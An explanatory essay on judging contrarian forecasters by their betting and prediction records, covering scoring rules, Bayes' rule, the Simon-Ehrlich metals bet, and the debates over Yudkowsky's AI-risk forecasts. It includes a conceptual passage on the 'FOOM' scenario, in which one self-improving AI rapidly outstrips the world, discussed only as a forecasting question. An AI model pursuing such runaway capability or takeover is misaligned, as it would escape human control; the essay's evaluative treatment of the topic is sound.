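# Using betting records and track records to judge a forecaster's contrarian claims

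## Bets and past forecasts as evidence about a forecaster

A betting record lists a person's public wagers, with their terms and results. A track record covers all of a forecaster's past predictions that anyone can check, whether right or wrong. Both become useful when a forecaster makes a contrarian claim, which is one the forecaster considers much more likely than most informed people do. The biologist Paul Ehrlich made one when he forecast massive famines for the 1970s and 1980s. The investment banker Matthew Simmons made another when he bet in 2005 that the price of oil would more than triple by 2010.

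Someone deciding how seriously to take a contrarian claim usually cannot test it, because the event has not happened yet and the arguments may take years of training to follow. But they can examine the forecaster's past bets and forecasts.

To judge a new claim by a forecaster's record, one must infer from the record how reliable the forecaster is, and then infer from that reliability how probable the claim is. Either inference can fail on its own, though people often treat them as one. A woman who has won ten bets may have accepted only safe ones, in which case her wins are poor evidence of reliability. Or she may be an excellent judge of elections who is now making a claim about physics. A claim can also be so improbable to begin with that it remains unlikely even when a reliable person makes it.

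### Odds, scores and Bayes' rule

Suppose Ann stakes $30 against Bob's $10 that some event will happen. If the event has probability p, Ann gains $10 with probability p and loses $30 with probability 1 − p. She comes out level on average when 10p = 30(1 − p), which gives p = 75%. This is her break-even probability, and the general rule is her own stake divided by the two stakes together. If Ann bets only to make money, she must think the event more than 75% likely, and Bob must think it less than 75% likely. (People also bet for other reasons, so odds can misstate belief.)

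A forecaster may instead publish probabilities, which a judge can check for calibration, meaning how closely they match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. It takes many forecasts to judge calibration, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

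The Brier score rewards both calibration and knowledge. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it; then average over all forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some writers add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures. Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

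The logarithmic score has the same property. It is the logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. An 80% forecast scores −0.32 if the event happens and −2.32 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for contrarian claims. Suppose a contrarian gives an event a 10% chance, everyone else gives it 1%, and it happens. The Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, so both forecasts look bad and nearly equal. The logarithmic scores are −3.32 and −6.64, and their difference shows that the event was ten times more probable under the contrarian's view than under the common one. This factor of ten is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of two is one bit of evidence, four is two bits, and ten is about 3.3 bits, the difference between the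 two logarithmic scores. Had the event not happened, the ratio would have favoured the majority by 0.99 to 0.90, or about a seventh of a bit. One hit on a long shot can therefore outweigh many misses, provided the forecaster said 10% and did not claim certainty.

Bayes' rule turns evidence into a new opinion. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

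Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a forecaster is reliable, which is odds of 1 to 4. The judge then sees the forecaster's record, which a reliable person would be four times as likely to produce as an unreliable one. The new odds are 4 to 4, or a 50% chance that the forecaster is reliable.

Suppose a judge gives a forecaster's new claim a 5% chance of being true before hearing who holds it, and that a reliable forecaster would assert 60% of the true claims of this sort and 10% of the false ones, while an unreliable forecaster would assert 30% of either. If the judge were sure the forecaster was reliable, the assertion would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the claim's probability from 5% to 24%. If the forecaster's good record leaves the judge only 50% confident of this, the ratio is 0.45 to 0.20, and the probability rises to about 11%. Without the good record, it would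 have risen to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but in general a record that greatly changes the judge's opinion of the forecaster may only slightly change the judge's opinion of the claim.

### The wager between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich

The best-known bet of this kind grew out of a disagreement about population growth. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), argued that population growth would exhaust the planet's resources and drive prices up steeply. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, argued that scarcity would lead people to economise, find new supplies and invent substitutes, so prices would come down again. In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet on the prices of raw materials, and he let Ehrlich choose the materials and any end date more than a year away.

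Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted. They picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at September 1980 prices. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference; if it had fallen, they would pay him. According to *Luck or Insight?*, a HumanProgress paper by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, the contract also voided the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date, a clause that few retellings mention. Written rules like these for deciding whether a predicted event has happened are called resolution criteria.

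All five metals became cheaper in real terms. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only a little. The whole basket fell by 36%, or $576.07 in 1990 dollars. Ehrlich posted a cheque for that sum in October 1990 but conceded nothing else. Donella Meadows quoted him as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far.

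Several researchers have since asked whether Simon was simply lucky, and their answers partly support Ehrlich's complaint, though a loser's protest after the fact deserves some suspicion. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) ran the same bet over all 99 ten-year windows from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average return of 12.8%. The window he and Simon actually used was among the fifteen worst for him, and the latest one, from 1998 to 2008, was the best. With 25-year windows, he would have won 59.5%.

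Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski reached a similar figure with a different method. In *Better lucky than good* (2022), they treated Simon as an investor who had sold Ehrlich's metals short, and they simulated price movements many times. Simon won 37% of the simulated bets, according to the passage quoted in *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), an economics blog post. They also found that Ehrlich would still have lost the real bet with a broader basket, though by a few hundred dollars less, so his bad luck was far more in the decade than in the choice of metals. In *Betting the Future of the Planet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin points out that the bet started in 1980, after ten years of mostly rising metal prices.

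These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Neighbouring windows in the count by Kiel and colleagues share nine of their ten years, and 108 years of prices contain only ten separate decades. A fair coin could easily come up heads in six of ten tosses. The result also depends on the measure. Pooley and Tupy replaced inflation-adjusted prices with the hours a blue-collar worker must work to buy the basket, and Simon won 54.2% of 110 windows. When they dropped the years in which the United States was at war, in the spirit of the void clause, his share rose to 69.9%. The two men bet on inflation-adjusted prices, though labour time may well be the better measure of abundance. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a fairly even split.

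The direction of metal prices over ten years is close to a coin toss, which limits what a single win can establish. Suppose, for illustration, that Simon's theory gave a 60% chance that the basket would get cheaper and Ehrlich's gave 20%. The result then favours Simon over Ehrlich by three to one, or 1.6 bits. It favours Simon over a person who has no theory of scarcity and says 50% by only 1.2 to one, about a quarter of a bit. On these numbers, the wager is some evidence against Ehrlich's confident forecast but almost no evidence that Simon had special insight.

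Ehrlich could reply that his theory concerned the long run and never implied anything as low as 20% for one decade. Ritchie grants the point for both men and calls the bet a poor test of either worldview. But a theory compatible with almost any ten-year price movement gains no support from a decade of rising prices either. Ritchie finds the long series more informative. Real prices of the five metals are not much different from those of 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This evidence, which the bet did not supply, moves her towards Simon. The long-run result also depends on the endpoint. Stephen Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that Simon would clearly have led for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

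Simon's full record is also more mixed than his 1980 wager with Ehrlich suggests on its own. After winning it, he offered Ehrlich a second bet at higher stakes. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider instead proposed betting on fifteen environmental trends, including warmer years and smaller tropical forests. Simon declined because he considered such trends only indirect measures of human welfare. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen. In 1996 he bet a forestry professor, David South, that the real price of timber would fall over five years, and he conceded the next year.

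### Why some economists want forecasters to bet

Although one bet proves little, some people make a principle of betting. Their usual argument starts from how little pundits ordinarily lose by being wrong. During the 2012 presidential campaign, the television host Joe Scarborough ridiculed the statistician Nate Silver for giving Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning what Scarborough considered a 50–50 race. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet, with the money to go to charity, and the public editor of *The New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, rebuked Silver for offering it.

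The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in a 2012 Marginal Revolution post, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. He argued that a bet costs insincere speakers more than sincere ones, because the insincere expect to lose more often, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. In a later post, *Bets and Beliefs*, he added that a tax also reduces the supply of whatever is taxed, so people who may have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

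Tabarrok responded to the worry that a wager would give Silver a stake in Obama's victory. He argued that a forecaster who believes his own number should be willing to take either side at the matching odds, then between 3 and 4 to 1, and could choose a side by flipping a coin. He suggested that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election. Silver would then have a strong incentive to get the probability right without having a stake in who won.

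Bryan Caplan, another economist, turned the idea into a code of conduct in Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012). He had won all 14 of his settled bets by June 2017. Anyone who takes the oath promises to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" when challenged, and to give probabilities whenever asked. Bettors must state any reservations before the bet, and losers must pay promptly without protesting that they were really right. The oath forbids remarks like Ehrlich's about the tenth floor. Winners may not shame losers, since a person who bet and lost has behaved better than one who only talked. Caplan puts the probability that the oath contains a mistake at 3%.

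Tyler Cowen, who writes *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, feared that a betting norm would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, that people remain free to think out loud and are taxed only if they also refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism. A reader called Philo, commenting under the oath, raised a problem that this reply doesn't address. Somebody always knows more about a given subject, and people who know more are the most likely to accept an open offer to bet. An honest amateur may therefore stay silent for fear of experts, which is good for accuracy but also removes some true and unusual opinions.

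Tabarrok's argument is also about sincerity, which bears on only part of the judge's first inference. Ehrlich appears to have believed his forecast, and his willingness to bet was good evidence of that, but it was poor evidence that the forecast was right. To assess accuracy, the judge needs results from more than one forecast.

### A bet beside a scored forecast

Silver both offered a bet and published a probability, so the two can be compared directly. The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* puts his forecast of an Obama win at 80.9% by the time the dispute became news. Obama won. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.036, against 0.25 for a 50–50 view, and the likelihood ratio is 0.809 to 0.5, or about 0.7 bits in Silver's favour. The even-money bet he offered carries much less information. Its break-even probability is 50%, so someone who thought Obama had a 55%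 chance could have made the same offer as someone who thought he had a 99% chance.

Accepting a bet shows only that a forecaster's probability was above or below the one implied by the odds, whereas a forecast states the probability itself. A bet also needs an opponent, so a betting record covers only opinions that someone else disputed, at odds both sides would accept. A forecaster can publish a probability without finding an opponent. But publishing is free, and a forecaster with no money or reputation at risk may put little thought into it. A bet records a stake that someone was willing to risk, and an opponent has usually read its terms closely. Some events have both bets and forecasts, because Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has turned Caplan's open bets into questions on which anyone can enter a probability.

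Neither method works well for claims about the distant future. David Henderson observes in Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* that long-run bets are hard to make because one party may not be around to pay or collect. Simon died in 1998 and Ehrlich in March 2026, with their disagreement about the long run still unresolved. A forecast about 2100 doesn't require a surviving opponent, but no one can score it before then. Contrarian claims are often this long-range, so judges often have to reason from a forecaster's record on other, shorter-term questions.

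The judge first collects the forecaster's whole record, including misses and refused bets, and uses the odds to work out what each bet implied about the forecaster's beliefs. The judge then estimates how strongly each result, and then all the results together, favour the forecaster over better-informed rivals or chance. Next, the judge checks what the bets tested, how often similar bold claims have come true, and whether skill on the old questions extends to the new one. The judge decides how far to move towards the forecaster's view only after completing these steps.

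## Collecting the whole record, misses included

Most people know only part of a forecaster's record, because admirers repeat the hits, critics repeat the misses, and few people mention the rest. This creates a selection effect, in which the predictions people see are not a fair sample of those the forecaster made. To avoid it, a judge has to choose which sources to search before knowing which predictions they contain.

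The judge first decides which sources and years to cover, for example every post on the forecaster's blog from 2005 to 2015. The judge then reads all of it and lists every checkable prediction, including the dull ones. For each prediction, the judge records the date, the exact wording and the probability the forecaster stated, or "none" if the forecaster didn't state one. Finally, the judge marks each prediction as right, wrong, open or too vague to score.

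Vague predictions stay on the list because their number matters. Someone with five hits and no other predictions has a better record than someone with five hits and eighty statements that would have fitted almost any outcome. If the forecaster has written too much to read, the judge can read everything from a few randomly chosen months, or one long document from end to end.

A 2022 dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record is a good test of this procedure. Yudkowsky founded the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has probably spent more time thinking about the dangers of AI than anyone else. By then he was writing that AI with goals unlike ours was virtually certain to kill everyone. Many researchers took the danger seriously, but few thought it nearly that likely, so his claim was contrarian even within his field.

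### Jotto999's four requirements

The dispute began in May 2022 with *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a Metaculus user who writes as Jotto999. It asks readers to imagine a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, adds that nobody can predict when recessions come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. For Jotto999, forecasts earn credit only if they meet four requirements:

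- The forecaster registers them in advance.
- They are clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened.
- They come with probabilities, so that others can check calibration.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

Few public figures meet this standard. The metals bet between Simon and Ehrlich meets only the first two requirements, and Nate Silver's forecast of an Obama win, taken alone, meets the first three.

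Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky wanted the credit without meeting the requirements. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for revising their AI dates too slowly and claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in an old debate about AI. But he published no probabilities that anyone could compare with theirs. He had said he thought naming particular years was harmful, and he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider" than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who never tests his intuitions can't know how good they are.

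The critic, Jotto999, had also been careless about wording. The first version of the post said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great forecasting record. Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" after Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, pointed out in the comments that none of the quotations contained such a claim.

Yudkowsky answered that one of his jibes had been a prediction. On 18 April 2022, after the Metaculus date for a weak form of general AI had moved about five years closer, he had asked what that forecast would look like in three more years. By 12 May it had moved about another five years closer. He counted this as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre objected that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the jibe.

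Another objection, from a commenter called artifex, was that the prediction was too easy. The Metaculus date jumps about so much that artifex gave 80% to another five-year shortening within three years. The date later moved from 2036 to 2043 in two months, and then back to 2038. If Yudkowsky's view made a shortening certain and everyone else gave it 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, or about a third of a bit of evidence. Yudkowsky's remark belongs under "too vague to score" on the judge's list, and would have earned him very little credit even if he had stated it clearly.

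Other readers found partial records that came closer to the standard. A registry of bets on LessWrong listed two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds. In the other he staked 1 against 20, so he needed only about a 5% chance of winning to break even, and a person who makes sensible bets at such odds will lose most of them. He also had a bet with Bryan Caplan that runs to 2030, and another with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

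His defenders also recalled hits. Peter McCluskey noted that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year. Another reader remembered hearing him say at a party in 2005 that an AI that beat Go champions would be a sign of real progress, but admitted never writing it down. The share purchase can go on the list, with a note that an admirer picked the example. The party remark can't, because there is no record from the time and people are more likely to remember such remarks when they turn out to be right.

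### Ben Garfinkel's list of misses

A month after Jotto999's post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's probabilities more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He listed six items as evidence, calling the first two "fairly clearcut" and the next three "somewhat disputable", and putting the last in its own category.

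The first item dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He also thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of this technology was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. A judge should assess the date and the predicted disaster separately. The date was wrong, but nobody has built such machines, so the claim that they would bring disaster remains untested.

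Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he wrote this, and that he has since disowned his early work. Garfinkel mentions both facts but counts the item anyway because the old belief closely resembles the current one. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than others that a new technology would soon kill everyone. He had also thought hard about nanotechnology, so his view was a considered one.

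Garfinkel seems right to keep the item, though I expect most people's judgement to improve after the age of twenty, and a retraction is some evidence of learning.

 The simplest course is to note his age beside the entry and do the tally both with and without it.

People disagree about whether Yudkowsky has retracted his early forecasts. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky writes about his early mistakes, he mostly discusses his failure to see how hard it would be to make AI safe, and says little about having expected new technologies too soon. Yudkowsky did once bring up the old dates, in a mock dialogue about "a certain teenaged futurist", and said in his defense that almost nobody in 1999 put probabilities on such forecasts. He admits the error there, but a reader could easily miss it.

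The second item is from 2001, when Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Both the range and the best guess were wrong. Garfinkel's heading for this item mentions only 2010, which makes the forecast sound narrower than it was. In the original passage, the institute also said that the date was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. It gave no probability. A forecaster who was 70% confident in each such range would expect to miss three in ten, so this one miss can't establish how overconfident Yudkowsky was.

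Garfinkel relies more on tone for that. The 2001 documentation for Flare, a programming language the institute planned to use to build AI, promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. But he says he has not evaluated the work on Flare or properly read two of Yudkowsky's technical papers from those years that he suspects have aged badly. A judge who follows the procedure would have to read them before entering anything in the record.

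The third item is the debate with Hanson, which needs longer treatment. The other three are criticisms rather than predictions. In the fourth, Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify his estimate at the time of a roughly 50% chance of doom. In the fifth, he says that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which start from theorems about consistent choice and draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. In the sixth, he says that Yudkowsky has not acknowledged his mixed record.

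These criticisms may all be fair, but no event has settled them. Some researchers still find the coherence arguments strong, and some put the chance of doom above 50%, so Yudkowsky's old figure looks reasonable or even low to them. Using the fourth item as evidence against his views on AI risk is close to circular, because only someone who already thinks he is wrong about AI risk would count it as a miss. Garfinkel tells readers to disregard it if they find his criticisms unfair. The six items therefore contain two resolved predictions, both wrong and more than twenty years old, and one large contested debate.

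### What a list of misses can show

Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a more favorable impression of Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because many people already held Yudkowsky in very high regard and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel was right to disclose the selection, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount the list.

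An invented example shows roughly how large the problem is. Suppose a forecaster has made 30 predictions, each at 70%, and 21 of them came true, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her admirers quote ten of the predictions, a critic lists another ten, and nobody mentions the rest. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that her 70% predictions come true 70% of the time against the hypothesis that they come true only 40% of the time. Each hit multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each miss halves it.

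| Predictions sampled | Right | Brier score | Likelihood ratio, reliable to unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The admirers' ten | 10 of 10 | 0.09 | 269 to 1 |
| The critic's ten | 4 of 10 | 0.33 | 1 to 7 |
| The ten nobody mentions | 7 of 10 | 0.21 | 6 to 1 |
| All thirty | 21 of 30 | 0.21 | 248 to 1 |

She looks excellent and somewhat underconfident on the admirers' ten predictions, but on the critic's ten she does worse than someone who answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. Both samples report her predictions accurately, but the ratios in the first two rows are wrong because they were calculated as if the outcomes had no influence on which predictions were included.

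A judge who knows the critic went looking for misses should draw a much weaker conclusion. Among thirty such predictions, a reliable forecaster would miss about nine and an unreliable one about eighteen, so a critic could find six misses in either record. The judge can learn little from the number of misses listed without knowing how many predictions they came from.

The same holds for Garfinkel's two clear cases. Almost anyone who writes boldly about technology for twenty years will get two big things wrong. The cases do refute the idea that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong, and they support Garfinkel's milder statement that the record is "at best fairly mixed". They are weaker support for his other conclusion, that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, because a tendency is a matter of proportion. (Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is the price of having original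 ideas, which is an argument about deference more than about the record.)

Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's post approvingly. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected that if loose, unscored successes don't count as a track record, loose, unscored failures don't either. He also found it odd to use the term so narrowly, since that would exclude both Linus Pauling's achievements in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, neither of which came with probabilities. Jotto999 answered that neither post amounted to a real forecasting record, but that critics may point to statements that look wrong when someone without such a record boasts of foresight.

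Bensinger is right about the symmetry, whatever one calls the evidence. He also guessed that a hundred forecasts of AI progress from each of the leading figures would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason on general AI. That may be too low. He endorsed a list of points by Elizabeth van Nostrand, who describes the trade-off well: many important problems don't lend themselves to narrow forecasts, but narrow forecasts are much harder to fake. A judge can record the two kinds of evidence separately, but must apply the same rule to hits and misses in each.

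### Scoring the debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky cites his debate with Hanson as a success, while Garfinkel cites it as a failure. The debate began on a blog in 2008 and was about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky expected a "FOOM", in which one AI improves itself and, within weeks or even hours, becomes far more capable than anything else on Earth. He pictured a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement". The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

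Garfinkel argues that the following decade counted against Yudkowsky, because progress came from huge amounts of computing power and data. He also writes that Yudkowsky thought the economy might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. A footnote gives the actual exchange, in which the figure came from Hanson. Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process, and that it would take "some number of years" to bring an AI to the critical point. Garfinkel considers the forecast extreme either way, which is reasonable, but the list should record what Yudkowsky said.

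Hanson also had misses. He admired CYC, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand so a computer could reason from them. He predicted that AI able to use CYC would be feasible "well before" AI able to use ordinary human writing. Zack Davis pointed out in the comments on Jotto999's post that large language models have clearly falsified this prediction, since they learn from ordinary writing and don't need CYC.

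Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress, assessed both Yudkowsky and Hanson in the same comments. He judged Yudkowsky to have been closer to right about how soon powerful AI would come and whether general methods would beat methods built for one task. He favored Hanson on whether a tiny group could take over the world, because AI projects had grown into billion-dollar efforts. Overall, he thought Yudkowsky's 2008 view had held up better.

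Christiano was most critical of Hanson's timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability and whether progress was speeding up. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, reported that reasoning by analogy had come 5% of the way in 20 years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 400 years. Christiano tried ten of Mitchell's letter puzzles on an OpenAI model available in 2022, and it got nine right.

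The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is more systematic and follows most of the procedure described above. The reviewer searched the 700-odd pages of the collected debate only for claims on which strong evidence had since come in. The post gives page references for each claim and separates the easier calls from the harder ones. The reviewer decided each call with an informal likelihood ratio, asking whether a believer in Yudkowsky's view or a believer in Hanson's would have been more surprised by what happened.

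| Claim, as Yudkowsky held it | Reviewer's call | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| CYC is a dead end | Yudkowsky | By 2011 Hanson had some doubts too |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly | Both men gave very wide ranges of dates |
| AIs will not easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Some readers would reverse the call |
| Advances in one AI project will help others little | Hanson | One reader thinks the post misreads Yudkowsky |
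| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson | Algorithms have also improved very fast |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right design | Unclear | A Go program did without human games, but language models feed on human text |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | Claim probably not made | Yudkowsky later said he had argued something similar |

Hanson wins three of the five easier calls, and the reviewer puts him slightly ahead. But readers of the post disputed one of those three. The reviewer had pointed out that engineers routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another. One reader answered that developers mostly train new models without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. If that reader is right, Yudkowsky wins three to two. The score shows very little, because it depends on one disputed call and the calls are not equally important.

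The last row shows why recollections need to be checked against the text. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans have no "Car Design Cortex" and yet can design cars, an argument that would now look prescient. The reviewer searched the whole document for the relevant words and did not find it. Yudkowsky may have made the argument somewhere else, but it can't go on a list drawn from this debate.

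Another reader suggested that if people still seriously disagree about how a prediction turned out after its date has passed, "it might have been astrology the whole time". That judgment is too harsh on the CYC call, which hardly anyone disputes, but it fits several of the other predictions. Both men were arguing about how intelligence works and weren't trying to write resolution criteria.

Later events have changed the evidence on some of the open items. In 2022 Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, guessed that he and eight other smart people could build a leading AI system within one or two years. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. As of the end of 2026, the strongest models come from large companies that spend billions of dollars on computing and sell access to the models. This makes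 the basement team look even less plausible and strengthens Hanson's position on this item.

Hanson's timeline has fared much worse. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. His forecast of centuries isn't strictly wrong until human-level AI arrives, but it would be hard to find anyone who would bet on it at even odds. Copies of human brains, which he thought slightly more likely to come first, still seem a long way off.

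The central question, whether one AI project will suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, is still open. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, and Yudkowsky expected this kind of feedback to produce a FOOM. So far, though, several rivals have stayed close together, which fits Hanson's view better. It was too early to mark Yudkowsky's prediction wrong in 2022, and it is still too early to mark it right. The judge should leave the question open and write down now what would settle it, such as one company's systems producing more new technology in a year than all its competitors combined.

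## Working out what a bettor believes from the odds

A bet's odds give a break-even probability, and the philosophy text *Probabilism* explains when this is also the bettor's own probability. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains. If the most Carla would pay for it is 70p, she gives rain a 70% chance. But a judge of public bets rarely knows the most a bettor would have paid. If Carla bought the ticket for 40p, her probability could be anything from 40% to 100%. If she also turned down a second ticket at 80p, it lies between 40% and 80%, and only further offers would narrow the range.

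Even these limits hold only if Carla cares about nothing but the money, trusts the seller to pay and learns nothing from the offer. In *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, the statistician Andrew Gelman lists several reasons bets may be a poor guide to beliefs. Betting markets charge fees, and a private opponent may not pay. The bettor has to find an opponent, who may know more. The public hears about some bets and not others. People also bet to make a point or for thrills. Gelman still thinks betting is useful, but only under certain conditions. A judge can often estimate how much each problem matters.

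### Payment, delay, stakes and the opponent's knowledge

Ann's bet of $30 against Bob's $10 breaks even if she has a 75% chance of winning. If she thinks Bob is only 80% likely to pay, a win is worth $8 to her on average, and she needs a 79% chance of winning (30/38) to break even.

A delay in the payout can matter more. Suppose two people each give $100 to a friend to hold for ten years, after which the winner takes the $200. If either person had instead invested their $100 at 3% a year above inflation, it would have grown to $134. A bettor therefore needs a 67% chance of winning (134/200) to break even on this even-money bet, so someone who sincerely believes they have a 60% chance can still refuse it.

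Small stakes have the opposite effect, because they let people accept bets they expect to lose. A man who gives his candidate a 30% chance and bets $20 on him at even odds loses $8 on average. He may think that a fair price for supporting his side in public, as a reader of Gelman's post suggested. If he bet $20,000, his average loss would be $8,000, so a judge can be more confident that a large bet is sincere. But large stakes also deter sincere people. A woman who has $50,000 and cares equally about each doubling of her wealth would need to be about 73% sure of winning before she staked $40,000 at even odds.

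The opponent's knowledge is harder to allow for. The philosopher Frank Ramsey warned in the 1920s that offering someone a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that we cannot simply equate betting odds with beliefs, because whether people accept a bet depends on what they would believe after hearing the offer.

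Suppose Dan gives an event a 60% chance, and a stranger offers to bet against it at even odds. Dan thinks half of such strangers know the outcome and offer only when they are sure to win, while the other half offer regardless. The offer is then twice as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. This lowers Dan's odds from 60:40 to 30:40, a probability of 43%, so he should decline. A judge would be wrong to conclude from his refusal that he had never believed his 60%.

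Rabinowicz and Eriksson also describe a bookmaker who makes people agree to take either side of a bet and only then tells them which side they have. People should be wary of this offer even at odds that match their beliefs, since the bookmaker may choose with better information. Alex Tabarrok's proposal that Nate Silver flip a coin for his side of the Obama bet avoids the problem, because the coin knows nothing about the election. (A bet can also affect the event itself. A man who bets that he will fall asleep tonight may lie awake because of it.)

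### Noah Smith's two inflation bets

The economist Noah Smith gives an example from his own betting in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He had bet another economist, Brad DeLong, a pizza dinner at 50-to-1 odds that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. Anyone who knew only of this bet would infer that Smith gave high inflation at least a 2% chance. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay under 5%, and had given him 25-to-1 odds. With both bets in place, Smith would break even if inflation stayed under 5% and come out 25 dinners ahead if it went over.

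Read separately, the two bets imply that Smith's probability was between 2% and 4%. That range is plausible, but a judge can't infer his belief from it, because the pair was worth taking whatever he believed. More generally, Smith says a bet can be a hedge, meaning a wager that offsets some other risk. An oil worker might bet on falling oil prices because the winnings would help if he lost his job. Smith says he made the first bet largely to publicise how low inflation was, and to have an excuse to go out for pizza.

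Smith's hedge may have been incomplete. DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, printed the terms, which include a condition that Smith's account leaves out. Smith could win only if unemployment also averaged at least 6% over the same year. Unless Chovanec's bet had a matching clause, high inflation with unemployment below 6% would have left Smith owing 26 dinners. The unemployment condition might also explain part of the gap between the two sets of odds, since high inflation with high unemployment is less likely than high inflation alone.

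Tyler Cowen tweeted that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." Bryan Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can tell from a stranger's investments what that person believes about economic policy. Most people also leave their investments alone for years while their opinions change. They treat different decisions separately, so someone who bets on inflation is probably thinking about inflation. Tabarrok, on Marginal Revolution, added that portfolios could fully reveal beliefs only if trading were free and there were an asset for every possible future. He thinks bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily".

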